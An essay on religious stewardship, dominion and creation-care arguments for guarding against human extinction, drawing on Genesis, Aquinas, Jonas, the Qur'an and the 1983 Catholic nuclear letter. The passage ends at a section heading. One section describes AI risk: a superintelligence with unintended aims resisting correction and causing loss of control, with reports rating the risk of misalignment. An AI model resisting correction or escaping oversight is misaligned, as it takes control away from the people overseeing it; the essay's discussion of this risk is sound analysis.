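# Stewardship, Dominion and Creation Care as Grounds for Guarding Against Human Extinction

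## Dominion, stewardship and existential risk: the texts and the terms

In Jewish and Christian ethics, stewardship is the view that humans manage a world that belongs to God and must answer to him for it. Dominion is the rule over other creatures that God gives humans in Genesis 1, and believers disagree about its limits. Evangelicals, the Protestants who most stress the Bible's authority and personal conversion, also use the term "creation care" for protecting the environment as a religious duty.

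Since the late 1960s, believers have mostly applied these ideas to pollution, vanishing species and the climate. Some have also concluded that if people hold the world in trust, they must reduce the risk of destroying themselves. This stewardship argument has appeared in religious debates over nuclear weapons, climate change and artificial intelligence. It is harder to assess than it looks, because the chapter that gives humans charge of the earth also tells them to subdue it, and many devout readers take that as a reason to build and to distrust warnings of catastrophe.

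### Rule and ownership in the Bible

On the sixth day of creation, in Genesis 1:26–28, God makes humans in his own image and gives them rule over fish, birds, livestock and everything that moves along the ground. He then blesses them and tells them to multiply, fill the earth, subdue it and rule. Theologians call this command the dominion mandate. Reformed Protestants more often say creation mandate or cultural mandate, because they think it covers farming, art, science and government as well as managing animals.

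Interpretations of human dominion in Genesis 1 depend mostly on two Hebrew verbs. *Kabash*, "subdue", is harsh, and the evangelical philosopher Garrett DeWeese does not soften it in *A Theocentric Environmental Ethic* (2023). It occurs fifteen times in the Hebrew Bible, including for the conquest of Canaan, forced servitude and, in the book of Esther, rape, and it implies that whatever one subdues will resist. *Radah*, "rule", occurs twenty-two times in the sense of ruling. It is a little gentler and does not specify how the ruler should behave. Leviticus 25:43 forbids a master to rule *harshly* over a fellow Israelite who has sold himself into service, and the adverb would be redundant if the verb already meant harsh rule. Ezekiel 34:4 condemns the leaders of Israel for ruling by force. The grant of dominion is also narrower than it sounds, because in the next two verses God gives humans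 and animals only plants to eat. God does not permit humans to eat meat until Genesis 9, after the flood.

The second creation story uses gentler verbs than the first. In Genesis 2:15 God puts the man in the garden of Eden to *abad* it and *shamar* it, to work it and take care of it. *Abad* also means "serve" and is the common word for worship, so DeWeese concludes that Adam's task was religious first and horticultural second. *Shamar* means "keep" or "guard"; Cain uses it when he asks whether he is his brother's keeper. DeWeese thinks the duty extends beyond the garden, because the Hebrew pronoun for "it" is feminine while the word for garden is masculine. On this reading, "it" is more likely the *adamah*, the ground or the earth as a whole. A pronoun is slim evidence for so broad a duty. Genesis 3:23 gives the reading some support, since God there sends Adam out of Eden to work the ground,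 but that verse uses only *abad*. In the next verse *shamar* is used of the cherubim, who guard the way to the tree of life.

Neither creation story calls Adam a steward. A steward looks after someone else's property, and the idea that the earth belongs to God comes from other books of the Bible. According to Psalm 24:1, "The earth is the Lord's, and everything in it." In Leviticus 25:23, God forbids the Israelites to sell land permanently, because the land is his and they live on it as foreigners and tenants. The same chapter orders them to leave their fields fallow every seventh year. 2 Chronicles connects their neglect of that rule with the exile in Babylon, when the land got its rest, which implies that the tenants could lose their tenancy. Readers who see the earth as a gift rather than a loan can cite Psalm 115:16, where the heavens belong to the Lord "but the earth he has given to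 man".

The figure of the steward comes from the Gospels. The Greek word, *oikonomos*, combines "house" and "law" and means a servant who runs his master's household. In Luke 12, Jesus contrasts a steward who feeds the household on time with one who decides that the master is late, beats the other servants and gets drunk. The master comes back without warning and punishes him. In Luke 16, a rich man hears that his steward is wasting his property and orders him to hand in his accounts. In the parable of the talents, in Matthew 25, the master by contrast punishes a servant for burying the master's money instead of trading with it. None of these stories is about nature, and the idea that Adam was this kind of steward in the garden is a reasonable inference by later readers.

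### Mastery and trust

On one reading of this material, dominion means mastery. God made the earth for human use, his image in humans sets them above it, and leaving nature untamed leaves his command unfulfilled. The English statesman and philosopher Francis Bacon gave an early statement of the hope behind this reading. He thought humans had too little power over nature, and he set out to remedy that. At the end of *Novum organum* (1620), his book on scientific method, he argues that the fall, the disobedience for which God expelled Adam and Eve from Eden, cost humanity both its innocence and its rule over creation. He says people can partly recover both in this life, innocence through religion and faith, and rule through the arts and sciences. In the preface to the *Great Instauration*, the larger project to which the book belonged, he wants the mind to "exercise its jurisdiction over the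 nature of things". But he held that people can command nature only by obeying it, which meant learning how it works, and he expected reason and true religion to govern the power they gained.

On the other reading, dominion is an office held on conditions. The theologian Jame Schaefer, in *Ecological Ethics*, cites Thomas Aquinas, who wrote in the thirteenth century that God's dominion is absolute and human dominion is limited. She also finds Christian writers from the third century to the fifteenth urging restraint in the use of other creatures. John Calvin, commenting on Genesis 2:15 in 1554, told his readers to regard themselves as God's stewards in everything they possessed, and said the owner of a field should pass it on to posterity in as good a state as he received it, or better. The stewardship reading, including its concern for later generations, is thus some four centuries older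 than the environmental movement.

On DeWeese's account, a steward values what the owner values and runs the estate as the owner would if present. DeWeese compares him to a medieval sheriff, who owes it to the king to collect taxes, keep out marauders and enforce justice in the county. The people of the county benefit, but they have no rights of their own against the sheriff. By the same logic, humans owe their duties concerning other species and future generations to God, not to those species or generations, and God would bring the complaint on their behalf. Secular philosophers have trouble saying whom human extinction wrongs when the people it prevents will never exist, but on DeWeese's account the wronged party is God, who exists whatever happens.

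The readings overlap more than their partisans tend to admit. DeWeese insists that stewardship includes dominion. On his reading, the world God calls "very good" in Genesis 1 is still imperfect, since bacteria mutate and geological faults slip, and a good steward would do something about both. His examples of subduing the earth are the defeat of smallpox and polio, preparation for earthquakes, and trees planted in Niger to hold back the Sahara. Schaefer reports that the Catholic bishops of the United States similarly adopted the steward as a model and added the "co-creator" to make room for human ingenuity. The Lutheran theologian Philip Hefner amended this to "created co-creator" to make clear that the human partner is not God's equal. Some advocates of building AI appeal to the dominion mandate in a similar way.

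### Lynn White's charge and the first replies

A lecture by Lynn White, a historian of medieval technology at the University of California, Los Angeles, turned these differences into a public dispute. On 26 December 1966, he told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that Christianity bore "a huge burden of guilt" for the ecological crisis. *Science* published the lecture the following March as "The Historical Roots of Our Ecologic Crisis".

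White argued that environmental damage came from the recent union of science and technology, both of which had developed in the medieval Latin West, and that how people treat nature depends on what they believe about their place in it. In his account, Western Christians believed that God had planned the physical creation for human benefit. They had also suppressed the pagan belief that trees, springs and hills have spirits, which had given people a reason to hesitate before felling a tree or damming a stream. He thought more science alone would not solve the problem, because science had absorbed the same arrogance toward nature. The remedy also had to be religious, and he proposed Francis of Assisi as a patron saint for ecologists. White was a Presbyterian minister's son who had studied theology under Reinhold Niebuhr, and he hoped that Christians would rethink their religion, though many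 readers took his argument for an outsider's attack on the faith. Others went further, including the historian Arnold Toynbee, who in 1973 traced pollution to the rise of monotheism itself.

Some of the replies to White were about Hebrew and history. Schaefer objects that White conflated the two creation stories and replaced "dominion" with "dominance". Biblical scholars date Genesis 1 to the sixth or fifth century BCE, when exiles from Judah were returning from Babylon to reclaim their land. Theologians who follow these scholars read "subdue" and "rule" as a charge to take over God's well-ordered creation and maintain it for him. That is a plausible account of the command's purpose, but it does less to soften the wording, and *kabash*, the Hebrew for "subdue", is still as rough a word as DeWeese says.

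According to DeWeese, the evangelical answer began with *Pollution and the Death of Man* (1970) by Francis Schaeffer, an American pastor and writer. Schaeffer wanted Christians to work for what he called a "substantial healing" of nature. *The Historical Roots of Our Ecologic Crisis* (2014), a post on the academic blog Inhabiting the Anthropocene, points out that his book reprints White's article in full and spends much of its length criticising paganism, which helps to explain why many evangelicals reject environmentalism as a false religion.

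James Nash, a Christian ethicist whom DeWeese quotes at length, granted that Christian traditions bore some of the blame but called the complaint "a serious historical oversimplification". He argued that dominion became a licence to destroy only after people separated it from the rest of Christian teaching. The historian Elspeth Whitney objected that White explained medieval technology by a single cause, and added that both White and his theological critics dwelt on beliefs and neglected economics and institutions. The philosopher Robin Attfield, in *Social History, Religion, and Technology*, has much sympathy with her but keeps beliefs and values among the causes. If beliefs about Genesis did little to produce the crisis, a better reading of it may not help much to end the crisis, and the same doubt applies to any appeal to stewardship against larger dangers.

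Many churches replaced dominion with stewardship, or trusteeship, fairly quickly. White, writing in the late 1970s, said the speed of the change amused him. He predicted that the churches would move on to a third biblical position, a "democracy of all God's creatures" in which humans are members but not managers. DeWeese, by contrast, objects that most Christian writers on the environment have avoided the dominion passages, which makes their ethics unbalanced and leaves the harder verses to others.

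The phrase "dominion theology" causes confusion because DeWeese and others use it for the teaching of Genesis 1:28 about nature, while in American politics it usually means a programme for Christian rule of society. The Calvinist minister Rousas John Rushdoony set out one version of that programme in *The Institutes of Biblical Law* (1973), arguing that civil governments should enforce much of the law of Moses. Some charismatic preachers teach another version, in which Christians should take the leading positions in government, business, the media and other spheres. Both groups cite the dominion mandate, and both extend it from animals and soil to other people, whom Genesis 1:28 does not include among the things humans are to rule. Since a great many Christians accept the mandate but reject the politics, "dominion theology" is best kept for the political programme.

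### Existential risk and the case of AI

The other half of the stewardship argument comes from secular philosophy. Nick Bostrom, in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" before its time or to ruin, drastically and for good, its chances of "desirable future development". In practice this means human extinction or something about as final. The second clause covers a civilization that collapses and never recovers, stagnates for good, or locks itself into a terrible condition such as an unending global tyranny. A war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors' descendants eventually rebuilt, and most of the pollution that troubled White falls far short of the definition.

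The definition is not religious, and a believer may object to parts of it. "Earth-originating intelligent life" could in principle survive as machines after the last human had died, which would be little comfort to anyone who thinks that God put his image in human beings. "Desirable" also leaves open who judges. DeWeese notes that some Christians apparently believe God will never allow humans to destroy his world while they carry out his command to subdue it. They could accept Bostrom's definition and still hold that no human action will ever meet it.

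AI is on the list because of what might follow from superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work. Developers train a model rather than writing its aims line by line, and their tests of its behavior can miss things. If a system abler than its makers had aims they never intended, it might resist correction, and the result could be a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no probability, mechanism or policy, which made it easier to sign. The companies kept building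 AI, and in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (November 2026), a critic who writes as So8res complained that their leaders still regularly acknowledge a sizable chance that superintelligence would destroy humanity, and excuse themselves by saying that they can race more safely than their competitors.

Evidence about existing models is less dramatic, but only partly reassuring. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models acting on aims their makers did not intend) as "low" in its August *Risk Report* (2026). A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the previous rating was "very low". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined the claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed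 with the rating as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They relied only on Anthropic's own internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Reassurance based on the models' limited abilities will weaken as companies improve them. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger from AI that speeds up AI research itself. It also rated the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July as low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

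## Would causing our own extinction betray a trust from God?

Written out in full, the stewardship argument has six steps:

1. The world and human life belong to God.
2. Humans hold power over them in trust.
3. The trust covers the continuance of humankind.
4. If humans destroyed humankind by their own act, they would breach the trust.
5. A duty not to breach a trust includes a duty to reduce any serious risk of breaching it.
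6. Advanced AI poses such a risk.

Anyone who accepts all six steps must conclude that humans owe it to God to reduce the danger from AI. The first two state the stewardship reading of the Bible. The fifth is common sense about trustees. We would blame a night watchman who left the vault open even if no thief came, though that does not settle how large a risk must be before the duty applies. The sixth depends on evidence about AI. The religious case depends mainly on the third and fourth, and the third is harder to establish.

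A steward is ordinarily responsible for the estate, not for ensuring that there will be future stewards. A man hired to look after a house, for example, must not burn it down, but he need not make sure that it always has a caretaker. When Calvin advised the owner of a field, he assumed that someone would be there to receive it. To reach step three, a believer needs some reason to think that God wants the human race to continue, or at least that he has not left its ending to human choice.

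### An argument from Thomas Aquinas

Stefan Riedener, a philosopher then at the University of Zurich, gives the most developed reasons in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (2021). He wanted to know whether Christians should agree with effective altruists, who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many of them give priority to preventing extinction because of how many people could live in the future. If humanity survives for another billion years, with ten billion people alive at a time and each living to a hundred, there will be 100 million billion future people. Raising the chance of that future by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth as much, in expected welfare, as saving a billion lives for certain. Riedener reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the number of future people. He starts from Aquinas because Christians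 have no single moral doctrine, and Aquinas's is among the most elaborate and influential.

He restricts his claim to what he calls "non-transitionary anthropogenic extinction", in which humanity literally dies out as a direct consequence of its own actions, before any non-human intelligence has taken its place. This excludes asteroids and supervolcanoes, as well as Bostrom's permanent tyrannies. He asks what humanity as a whole ought to do, and sets aside what any one person owes.

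Riedener's first consideration comes from natural law. Aquinas thought that God's reason orders the universe and that humans cannot see God's plan directly but can infer part of it from the inclinations God has given them. Like all things, humans tend to preserve their own being. Like other animals, they mate and raise offspring. As rational creatures, they also seek the truth about God. Preserving the species falls under the inclination to mate and raise offspring, and Aquinas held that the duty to procreate falls on humanity as a whole, not on each person. If humanity ended itself, nobody would be left to carry out that duty. Humans would also lose every other good they were made for, since all of these depend on survival, and they would get no second chance. Riedener calls this a total moral failure of the species.

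This is the most direct support for step three, because it makes continuing the human race part of what God appointed humans to do. But Aquinas used the same natural law theory to prohibit any intercourse that the couple know to be infertile, a ban many Christians now reject. Riedener also concedes that Paul seems to have wished everyone celibate, and that the Cathars, a medieval sect, thought reproduction evil. He replies that whatever natural law implies about contraception or childless lives, it can hardly permit a whole species to eradicate itself without heirs. His reply seems right for anyone who thinks natural inclinations reveal God's will. Anyone who doubts that they do will have to rely on his other two considerations, which do not depend on this one.

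The second consideration is pride. Aquinas followed Augustine in treating it as the gravest sin, and defined it as reaching for an excellence beyond what God has assigned. God keeps decisions over life and death for himself. In most scenarios where humans cause their own extinction, they fall victim to a technology they believed they could control, whether a weapon, a pathogen or an AI. They would have overrated their mastery and so decided the fate of everyone who might have lived. This bears on step four because it explains why ending humankind would wrong God as well as being a disaster for humans, since the steward would have disposed of something that was never his.

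It is hard to call an accident proud, because engineers who misjudge a danger may be ignorant, or hurried by competitors, without any wish to be like God. Riedener also has to extend what Aquinas wrote about killing to cover preventing people from coming into existence. He admits that he has not found Aquinas discussing whether contraception intrudes on God's authority over life, though the Catholic Church later argued that it does.

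His third consideration is the value of what would be lost. Aquinas thought that humans are the only creatures with bodies who can know God, and that this ability makes them God's image. A world of flourishing societies would therefore differ in kind from a world containing one lizard that enjoys the sun, whereas a utilitarian would see only a difference of degree. Nothing in the lizard's world bears God's image, and Aquinas held that the perfection of the universe depends on its containing many kinds of goodness. If God is the wronged party, as DeWeese holds, this loss gives God a specific ground for complaint.

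### What a careful steward may risk

Some believers might grant all this and still see no need to act, most simply because they trust in providence, God's government of the world. Riedener replies that a Christian may believe that even a fatal car crash has its place in God's plan, but must still stop at red lights and check the brakes. Riedener also does not think the Bible promises humanity's survival. After the flood, God promises only that water will never again destroy all life, and in Revelation 20 the nations gather for war shortly before earth and heaven disappear.

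A second excuse is that nobody who builds a dangerous technology intends to destroy humanity. Under the doctrine of double effect, which comes from Aquinas, a person may cause a harm he foresees but does not intend, such as killing an attacker to save his own life, if the harm is proportionate to the good he seeks and necessary for achieving it. Riedener points out that Aquinas also held a man in a sense guilty of homicide if he killed by accident without taking due care. A professor who speeds over a crosswalk to reach a faculty meeting on time intends no harm but still does wrong. Riedener thinks humanity is doing much the same, since it could take far more care and still keep most of the benefits of its technologies.

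One passage in Aquinas helps the other side. He says that bad consequences do not make an act worse if they follow from it only by accident and seldom. Riedener says this cannot be right, because someone who throws stones off a cliff does wrong even if they would kill a passer-by only one time in twenty. He would replace Aquinas's rule with expected value, which multiplies the size of a harm by its probability. This is a sensible repair, but it brings a method that utilitarians favour into an argument that was meant to avoid utilitarianism.

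Riedener argues that distance in time does not weaken the duty to refrain from destroying humankind. He accepts that distance matters for charity, since Aquinas said that people should love those close to them more, and the Good Samaritan helped the man he found on the road. But he thinks refraining from destroying humankind is like refraining from murder, and a killing that takes effect in a thousand years is as wrong as one that takes effect in a month. He concludes that the duty is "perfect", so that no amount of help for the poor can make up for neglecting it. The duty still has limits, since Christians may not kill, lie or steal to reduce the risk of extinction.

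This is Riedener's boldest conclusion, and his argument doesn't fully support it. Under the doctrine of double effect, a risk is wrong only if it is out of proportion to the benefit, so people have to weigh the benefits before they know whether they have a perfect duty to stop. A duty not to destroy also falls most heavily on those creating the danger. Riedener avoids this problem at first by treating humanity as one agent, but he concludes that individual Christians have strong reasons to give to risk reduction ahead of disaster relief. A nurse who has no part in building AI does not obviously breach a trust by giving to a flood appeal instead. The argument applies much more strongly to the companies that develop AI systems, the investors who fund them and the governments that could restrain them.

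### Abraham's descendants and the date of the end

The Bible has only a small part in that argument but a much larger one in Piotr Wygnanski's *A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk* (2022), which he wrote for a Catholic publication and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Wygnanski is a priest who trained as an electronic engineer and was working on a doctorate in theology at Durham University when he wrote it. He argues that Christians formed their doctrines when nobody could imagine humans ending the human race, and that theologians must now take into account the power to annihilate that humans have had since 1945, which the philosopher Günter Anders called the *potestas annihilationis*.

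Wygnanski finds several signs that God wants a long human future. God promises Abraham as many descendants as there are stars. Jesus sends his followers to make disciples of all nations and sets no date for finishing. According to 2 Peter 3, the Lord seems slow because he is patient and wants everyone to repent. Some of the Church Fathers, early Christian writers whose views carry special authority, also welcomed a delay in the end of the world. Justin Martyr thought God was holding back the world's destruction for the sake of the Christians in it, and Tertullian prayed for the end to be postponed. Wygnanski follows the theologian Christopher Hays and his collaborators, who infer that God has not fixed the date of the end and that it depends partly on what humans do.

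If that is so, humans can fail. Wygnanski thinks the species could squander its vocation, just as a young person can. He sees no reason to assume that Christ would return at the moment of a man-made extinction, and counting on this would mean using the last day as "history's safety net".

The Fathers provide good but limited evidence. They valued time because it allowed more people to be saved, and a Christian who agrees has a strong reason not to cut it short. But many of them also believed that prayer and penitence could hasten the end, and a few verses after the passage about patience, 2 Peter describes its readers as speeding the day of God's coming. The promise to Abraham is weaker evidence because "as the stars" is most naturally read as a figure of speech, though one sympathetic commenter on Wygnanski's post took it literally and inferred an intergalactic empire of 300 billion trillion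 descendants.

God's promises also raise the objection, made by a former Catholic in the comments under Wygnanski's post, that God would not permit extinction. The commenter argued that there must be people left when Christ returns, because the creeds say that he will judge the living and the dead, Paul describes believers who are still alive at his coming, and Jesus says that the gates of Hades will not prevail against his church. Wygnanski answered that individuals can be lost despite God's hopes for them, and that people of deep faith still look both ways before crossing the road. The commenter replied that scripture reveals that some individuals will be lost but seems to declare the opposite about the species. The texts support the commenter better than Wygnanski. A blog review, *Christians and effective altruism*, argues that if God will never let humanity die out, work to prevent extinction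 makes no difference to whether it happens. The book under review, *All the Lives You Can Change*, had suggested that God may save humanity through the people who do that work. The reviewer objects that the same reasoning would justify any work, however useless it looked. This is a real problem for someone choosing between charities, but a steward has to answer for his conduct as well as for the result. The drunken steward in Luke 12 would be no less guilty if his master had always planned to come home in time to save the house. The promises also guarantee very little, since a few survivors would fulfil them even if a war or an AI killed nearly everyone.

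### Hope for the future and hope for eternity

People who agree that they ought to protect distant generations rarely do much about it. In *Motivation from Joseph Ratzinger’s Eschatological Realism for Protecting Humanity’s Future*, Wygnanski (2024) looks for a remedy in the early work of Ratzinger, the German theologian who became Pope Benedict XVI. Eschatology is the part of theology that deals with death, judgment and the end of the world. Wygnanski argues that the usual motives fail when the people to be protected live far in the future. Self-interest fails because future people can do nothing for us. It is hard to feel sympathy for people who may never exist, loyalty to a group weakens as the group grows, and moral principle raises the difficult question of whether such people have rights.

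Ratzinger thought a perfect future society was a poor thing to hope for, because it always belongs to some later generation. He compared those who work for it to Tantalus, who in Greek myth reaches for fruit that stays beyond his grasp. He contrasted this with eternity, which enters the present whenever someone does God's will, rather than coming later. He held that all Christians, including the dead and those still to be born, belong to one body with one destiny, and he doubted that anyone could be fully at peace while others suffered on their account. Wygnanski concludes that a Christian can love future people as members of the same body, whereas a secular thinker can care about them only as an abstraction.

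Wygnanski says he is explaining how believers might be moved to act, and leaves it to others to show that they should. He gives no evidence that Christians who hold this doctrine do more for the future than other people. The doctrine also leaves a gap at step three, because love for future members of the body is a reason to treat them well only if they come to exist. He binds believers to their successors "no matter how far into the future God wills them to be", which leaves it to God whether there are any. And someone whose hope is in eternity could mind the loss of the earthly future less than a utopian would. The case in his earlier article for giving people time to repent is more helpful on this point.

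### A world with no one to repair it

A midrash (rabbinic commentary on scripture) in Kohelet Rabbah, a collection on Ecclesiastes, comes closer to the idea of an irreparable breach. God leads the first human around the trees of Eden, points out their beauty and says that he made them all for the human's sake. He then warns the human not to corrupt or destroy the world, because "if you corrupt it there is no one to repair it after you", in the translation in the Jewish Theological Seminary's *Between Hope and Doubt*. God still calls it "My world", although he has just said that he made it for humans, so the passage combines the gift with God's ownership in a way that Genesis 1 does not.

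The question in Ecclesiastes 7:13, who can straighten what God has twisted, expresses resignation. Noam Zion, in *The Natural World Threatened by Human Destruction*, shows how the rabbis reversed it. In their version humans do the twisting, and they must hold back because they can ruin the world but cannot mend it. Zion also quotes the Hasidic master Nahman of Bratslav, who taught that anyone who believes in the power to ruin should believe in the power to fix. Nahman may well be right about a polluted river, but after human extinction nobody would be left to attempt a repair.

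The midrash adds that Adam's wrongdoing will bring death on the righteous Moses, many generations later. In the Hebrew text on Sefaria, the rabbis liken Moses to a son who asks what sin he is being held for and is told it was his mother's. They are concerned with descendants who suffer for what others did, and do not discuss a world without descendants. So the passage strengthens step four, on whether ruin would be a breach of trust, but is less helpful on whether God requires humanity to continue.

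In *Technology and Responsibility*, a lecture to scholars of religion, the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1972) argued that all earlier ethics had taken the presence of humans in the world for granted. Commands such as "love thy neighbor" concern people who are alive at the same time, and they date from an age when human action was too weak to do nature lasting harm. Because modern technology had ended that age, Jonas proposed a new imperative, to act so that the effects of one's action are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He also stated it as a ban on compromising the conditions for humanity's indefinite continuation on earth, and he addressed it to public policy more than to private conduct.

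Jonas argued that this rule could not rest on Immanuel Kant's requirement that people act only on principles they could will as universal law without contradiction. There is no contradiction in the thought that humanity will end, or that people now living will secure their happiness in a way that prevents later generations from existing. The rule could not rest on the happiness of future people either, because Jonas thought humanity ought to continue even if misery always outweighed happiness. He wrote that the rule's ultimate grounding "can only be metaphysical", and suggested that human existence is the premise of all obligation, since without humans nobody would have duties.

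That thought is suggestive, but the premise of an obligation need not itself be obligatory. Promises require people to make them, yet nobody has a duty to ensure that such people continue to exist. Jonas knew that he had not solved this problem. Late in the lecture he admits he is stuck and wonders whether any ethics can restrain such powers without a sense of the sacred, though he did not think people could become religious just because they needed religion. He tried again in a 1979 book, translated as *The Imperative of Responsibility*. According to *The Ethics of Responsibility* (Theis, 2019), he there derived the duty from ontology, the study of being, and from the question of why humans should exist at all.

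A believer can answer that question more briefly by saying that God wanted them to. Jonas had already imagined a version of this answer, which he offers as a myth, in "The Concept of God After Auschwitz" (1968), an essay that Manchester Jewish Studies' *Darwin's Jews* reprints. In the myth, God gave up all power to interfere in the world so that it could exist, and waited while life evolved. When humans appeared, God's image passed into "man's precarious trust", for them to complete, save or spoil. Jonas ends by saying that the nuclear bomb endangers that image as never before.

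In this theology, steps three and four need no further argument, because God's own fate depends on human survival and conduct. It also leaves no hope that God will step in, since he no longer can. Accepting it means giving up God's omnipotence. Jonas did so willingly, because he thought a God who was both good and all-powerful would be unintelligible after Auschwitz, but most Jews, Christians and Muslims would refuse. Jonas did not quite believe the story himself, and said in his memoirs that he had no faith in a personal God.

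### *Khalifa* and *amana*

The Qur'an has words for trusteeship that Genesis lacks. A *khalifa* is a deputy who acts on another's authority, and an *amana* is a trust. In Qur'an 33:72 God offers the trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which are afraid of it and refuse. Humans accept it, and prove "unjust and ignorant".

*Al-Mizan*, a covenant on the environment that Llewellyn and Khalid (2024) wrote with other Muslim scholars, is the fullest recent statement of what these ideas require. The United Nations Environment Programme helped organise the drafting, and more than 300 Islamic institutions and international partners received the first draft for comment. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2024) reports that the covenant's sponsors launched it in Nairobi that February and hoped it would be an Islamic equivalent to Pope Francis's environmental encyclical, although no Muslim body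 has authority comparable to the pope's.

Llewellyn and Khalid take the trust to mean that humans must answer to God for their beliefs, intentions and actions, and for the consequences. They see being a *khalifa* as a test more than a privilege, and compare the *khalifa* to a shepherd whom God will question about the flock. They remark that humans are supposed to protect the earth from ruin but have to protect it mainly from themselves. In their view, humans must care for every species and every generation until the Day of Resurrection.

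No one can foresee the effects of an action over such a period, so Llewellyn and Khalid ask whether the demand is impossible to meet. They answer that people owe God their honest best, and that he burdens nobody beyond what they can bear. Jonas was stricter. He thought people should do less because their power to act had outgrown their ability to foresee the results. The two answers are compatible, since a person's honest best may include not building something dangerous, but Llewellyn and Khalid's answer could more easily comfort someone who has already decided to build it.

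The covenant is about climate and vanishing species, and it strongly supports step four. In it, whoever ruins the earth abuses the trust and will answer for it. It gives less support to step three. Llewellyn and Khalid say that humans cannot destroy the earth or wipe out all life on it, that they would probably not survive a mass extinction of their own making, and that God is able to replace them with a new creation. They mean this as a warning, and people who brought this on themselves would certainly have broken the trust. But unlike the midrash, in which no one comes after us, the Qur'an describes a God who can appoint someone else and whose purposes need not depend on the human race.

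### Would other creatures be better off without humans?

If humans hold the trust for the benefit of all creatures but are destroying the others, the most useful thing they could do as stewards might be to disappear. Llewellyn and Khalid do not draw this conclusion, but much of what they say could support it. They deny that other creatures exist only, or even mainly, for human use. They retell a saying of Muhammad in which a prophet burns an anthill because one ant stung him, and God rebukes him for destroying a community that proclaimed God's glory. They also observe that when past civilizations collapsed, the forests grew back over them.

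One reply is that most events that could cause human extinction would also wipe out many other species. A nuclear war or runaway climate change would kill enormous numbers of animals, and a superintelligence with unintended aims that destroyed humanity would have no obvious reason to spare forests. This is true of most of the dangers on Bostrom's list, but an engineered disease that infected only humans would leave other species unharmed.

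Riedener would reply that creation would lose the only embodied creatures that can know God. He rejects Aquinas's view that animals exist for human use and suggests that dominion may mean loving and respectful guardianship, but he insists that the world would be different in kind without humans. This is harder for a Muslim reader to accept, because if every anthill proclaims God's glory, the praise would continue after the last human died. Llewellyn and Khalid also cite Qur'an 40:57, which says that the creation of the heavens and the earth is greater than the creation of humankind.

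The best reply is that a steward who is damaging the estate should stop, but has no authority to decide for the owner that the estate would be better with no steward, least of all by killing the rest of the household. The flood story in Genesis fits this well. God regrets having made humans and resolves to wipe out people and animals together, but then saves a human family and puts the animals in its care. The decision to end or spare humankind is God's throughout. This reply works even if the animals really would be happier alone, and it does not require humans to be the most valuable things in creation. It supports only a modest version of step three, but that is enough for step four. The trust forbids humans to end humankind, but does not necessarily oblige them to make it last as long as possible or to fill the galaxy with descendants.

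Extinction is harder to judge when humans have made their own successor, as they might with AI. In the loss of control that many researchers fear, a superintelligence would still be running after the last human had died. This scenario is arguably outside the kind of extinction Riedener discusses, although he names AI among the dangers. He asks whether people who turned themselves into a non-human AI would have failed in their purpose, by letting the species end, or fulfilled it, by perfecting their ingenuity, and he leaves the question open. His first two considerations still seem to apply to a hostile takeover, since the species would end and the AI's makers would have overrated their control. It is unclear whether the third applies, because nobody knows whether a machine could know God in the sense Aquinas meant.

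In 1972 Jonas asked what standards and knowledge anyone could rely on to redesign the human race. His imperative protects "genuine" human life, which suggests that a cleverer replacement would not satisfy it. Llewellyn and Khalid quote two verses that support a similar view. In Qur'an 30:30 God's creation is not to be altered, and in 4:119 Satan vows to make people alter it. They apply the verses to human nature and the natural world, but a Muslim who applied them to AI would find it hard to see a machine that had displaced humanity as the new creation God might appoint.

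## Nuclear weapons: the American bishops' letters of 1983 and 1986

The churches first applied their teaching on creation to human self-destruction in response to nuclear weapons. In the early 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union were enlarging arsenals that could already ruin both countries. The American Catholic bishops published a pastoral letter on the danger in 1983, and the United Methodist bishops published one in 1986. Both groups started where the six-step stewardship argument does, with the beliefs that the world is God's and that humans have acquired the power to wreck it. They disagreed about deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening retaliation, which the Catholics accepted on conditions and the Methodists rejected.

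### Genesis and just war in the Catholic letter

In *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), the National Conference of Catholic Bishops told Catholics to read Genesis "with a new awareness", because each superpower could now threaten the whole planet. The bishops wrote that every sin is a confrontation between creature and creator, and that nuclear war would be the most graphic case because it would endanger human beings, their civilization and "even the created order itself". Near the end, they wrote that theirs was "the first generation since Genesis with the power to virtually destroy God's creation".

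These passages fill only a few of the letter's 339 numbered paragraphs. Most of the moral reasoning comes from the just-war tradition, which the bishops traced to Augustine. That tradition begins with a presumption against war, which a state may override only if it meets several conditions, such as a just cause, a right intention and the exhaustion of peaceful alternatives. Once at war, the state must follow the rules of discrimination, which forbids direct attacks on civilians, and proportionality, which forbids harm out of scale with the good an attack can achieve.

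By these rules, the bishops condemned any nuclear attack on a city, even in retaliation for attacks on American cities. They could not imagine a situation that would justify using nuclear weapons first. They were also very doubtful about a "limited" nuclear response to a nuclear attack. They asked whether leaders would know what was happening, whether commanders could keep to military targets amid the confusion, and whether anyone could rule out a computer error. They put the burden of proof on those who thought such a war could stay limited.

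All these verdicts would stand without the passages about Genesis. The bishops use creation mainly to explain why nuclear war is a religious subject, and why it would wrong God as well as the people it killed. But their argument about first use resembles the stewardship argument. They said that nobody had any experience of controlling a nuclear war, that much testimony suggested nobody could, and that there was therefore "no moral justification for submitting the human community to this risk". They did not claim that one small strike was certain to end in catastrophe. This is precautionary reasoning, although they reached it through proportionality.

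### Accepting deterrence on conditions

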